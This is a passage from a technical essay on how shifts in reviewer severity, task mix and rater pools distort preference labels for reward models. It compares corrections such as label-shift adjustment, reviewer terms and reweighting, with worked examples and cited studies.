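A team whose approval rate has changed might use a standard correction for label shift, which assumes that only the proportions of approved and rejected outputs have changed. If approval falls from 80% to 60%, the odds of approval fall from 4 to 1.5, so the correction multiplies the odds in every prediction by 0.375, which turns a prediction of 80% into 60%.

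Suppose reviewers approve 90% of outputs on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, and easy tasks make up three-quarters of the work in March. Overall approval is 80%. It could later fall to 60% because easy tasks drop to a quarter of the work, or because every reviewer becomes stricter while the mix stays the same.

| March prediction | After correction | True rate if only the mix changed | True rate if only severity rose |
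|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (easy tasks) | 77% | 90% | 72% |
| 80% (a rare kind of task) | 60% | 80% | 54% |
| 50% (hard tasks) | 27% | 50% | 23% |

If only the mix of easy and hard tasks changed, every corrected prediction is wrong. March's predictions already average 60% on April's tasks because more of those tasks are hard. Correcting them counts the same change twice and lowers the average to 40%.

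If severity rose, the correction moves predictions in the right direction but not far enough. It lowers the log-odds by 0.98, but severity has to rise by 1.23 to bring average approval down to 60%. These two amounts would be equal only if every output had the same chance of approval.

A common version of the correction estimates the new approval rate without any new labels. Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, describes how it works. A classifier trained on old data makes predictions for the new data, and the method solves for the label proportions that would produce those predictions. In the example, a classifier that predicts approval for easy tasks and rejection for hard ones would have predicted approval for 84% of March's approved outputs and 37.5% of its rejected ones. If q is April's approval rate, label shift implies that

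share of predicted approvals = 0.84q + 0.375(1 − q)

When the mix changes, the classifier predicts approval for only 25% of April's outputs. Solving for q gives an approval rate of about −27%, which is impossible and therefore a clear warning. A rise in severity is worse because it gives no such warning. The outputs don't change, so the classifier still predicts approval for 75% of them, and the method concludes that approval is still 80%. Kimura's own version adds a measure of uncertainty and shares information between similar labels, but relies on the same assumption.

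### Reviewer terms and batch terms

A team that trains on approvals can give each reviewer i a severity term during training, so that the log-odds of approval are

r(x,y) − s_i

It then drops s_i when it uses the reward model. Reviewer terms can remove the false penalty on concision from the earlier example if the reviewers rate enough of the same outputs. They don't help with comparisons, because s_i cancels, but a decisiveness term for each reviewer could.

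A single term for each batch is simpler and needs no reviewer identities, but it can hide a real improvement. Suppose the same reviewers approve 73% of an old model's outputs in March and 82% of a new model's in April because average quality rose from 1 to 1.5. A reward model can fit these rates equally well by scoring the new outputs 0.5 higher, or by scoring both models' outputs equally and adding a batch term of +0.5 for April. Including some of the old model's outputs in April's batch would distinguish the two explanations. A reviewer term carries the same risk if the reviewer joined when the model changed.

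### Reweighting to a target pool

Reweighting gives more influence to reviewers from groups that the pool under-represents. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) traced the effect of this correction on the trained language model. They used the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies to draw panels of 145 people from PRISM's reviewers, roughly matching American adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion.

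Researchers trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on the comparisons from a single panel, and another on everyone's comparisons, with each person weighted by their chance of being drawn. GPT-5.2 then compared the models' answers to 3,000 questions, based on 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on. The weighted model beat an unweighted one 52.0% of the time (interval 50.6% to 53.4%), and the panel model beat the unweighted one 61.8%.

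The first result is small, and demographic weighting may not explain all of it, because the weighted version also counted each person equally before applying the weights. The unweighted version gave more influence to people who had supplied more comparisons.

Better representation probably doesn't explain why one panel did so much better than weighting, because Sana and colleagues prove that weighted training has the same objective as the average over all possible panels. The panel model had a tenth as many comparisons and the same number of training steps, so it saw each comparison about ten times as often. Shortening its training left the ranking unchanged, so repetition may not fully explain the result either. The panel could also have been a lucky draw. A random panel of the same size would be a useful control, but the main comparison doesn't include one. The panel matched American demographics,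 but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States.

### Paired collection and relabelling

Asking reviewers to compare outputs instead of approving or rejecting each one removes the effect of their severity but not differences in taste, and scores for different tasks still lack a common scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* notes that the theory doesn't require both outputs to answer the same prompt. Comparing a program with a poem would put their scores on one scale. The reviewer's severity would still cancel, but the task offset h would not.

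Having new reviewers relabel some of the old reviewers' outputs helps the team check whether judging has changed, which it needs to know before it chooses a correction. Relabeling doesn't correct anything by itself, but it does provide the overlap that reviewer terms depend on.

### Dropping reviewers

Some teams discard the labels of people who often disagree with others. Stiennon and colleagues tried this in their summarisation project and saw no improvement. However, that is only one project, and the researchers were already training and monitoring the reviewers closely. It is still sensible to drop people who approve everything without reading.

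Discarding disagreement among raters can make training less effective. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers, then trained models to be less toxic. Training on all the ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.158 for training on majority votes and 0.039 for training only on answers whose raters all agreed. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so the model trained on unanimous ratings had far less data, which may account for much of the difference.

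A filter can also change the pool's standards, as when the more consistent PluriHarms reviewers turned out to be the stricter ones.

| Correction | What it can fix | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label-shift correction | A true change in label proportions alone | Wrong for a new task mix and inexact for severity |
| Reviewer terms | Differences in severity in approvals and ratings | Needs shared outputs and several labels per reviewer |
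| Batch terms | A change in severity between batches | Can erase a real improvement |
| Reweighting | A recorded group's wrong share of the labels | Misses differences within groups |
| Paired collection | Severity and the task offset | Leaves differences in taste and decisiveness |
| Relabelling shared outputs | Uncertainty about whether judging changed | Costs extra labels and needs another method to correct the change |
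| Dropping reviewers | Careless work | Can remove honest disagreement and shift the pool |

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have changed only the reviewers and followed the effect through a reward model to the trained language model. Companies may have run one privately.

The closest published work is another experiment by Ali and colleagues, who trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings in each pair of groups. They repeated this with seven base models and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. In all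 three comparisons, the better-scoring model was trained on ratings from the group that had rated the original answers more harshly.

This suggests that changing the pool of raters can affect the finished model, but some of the difference could come from which answers each group happened to see. Each person rated only five of 1,761 answers, so the two groups largely judged different samples. Repeating the training on seven base models doesn't rule this out, because all seven learned from the same ratings. The models were also trained by direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use a reward model.

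A team could test how the choice of reviewers affects a trained language model by using the dataset that Jha analysed, which already has labels from both crowd workers and experts for every comparison. The team could train one reward model on the crowd workers' labels and another on the experts', then use each to train the same language model several times. A third panel would compare the resulting models' responses to new prompts. The team should also split the crowd workers at random into two halves and repeat the training with each half's labels, to measure how much the models differ by chance.
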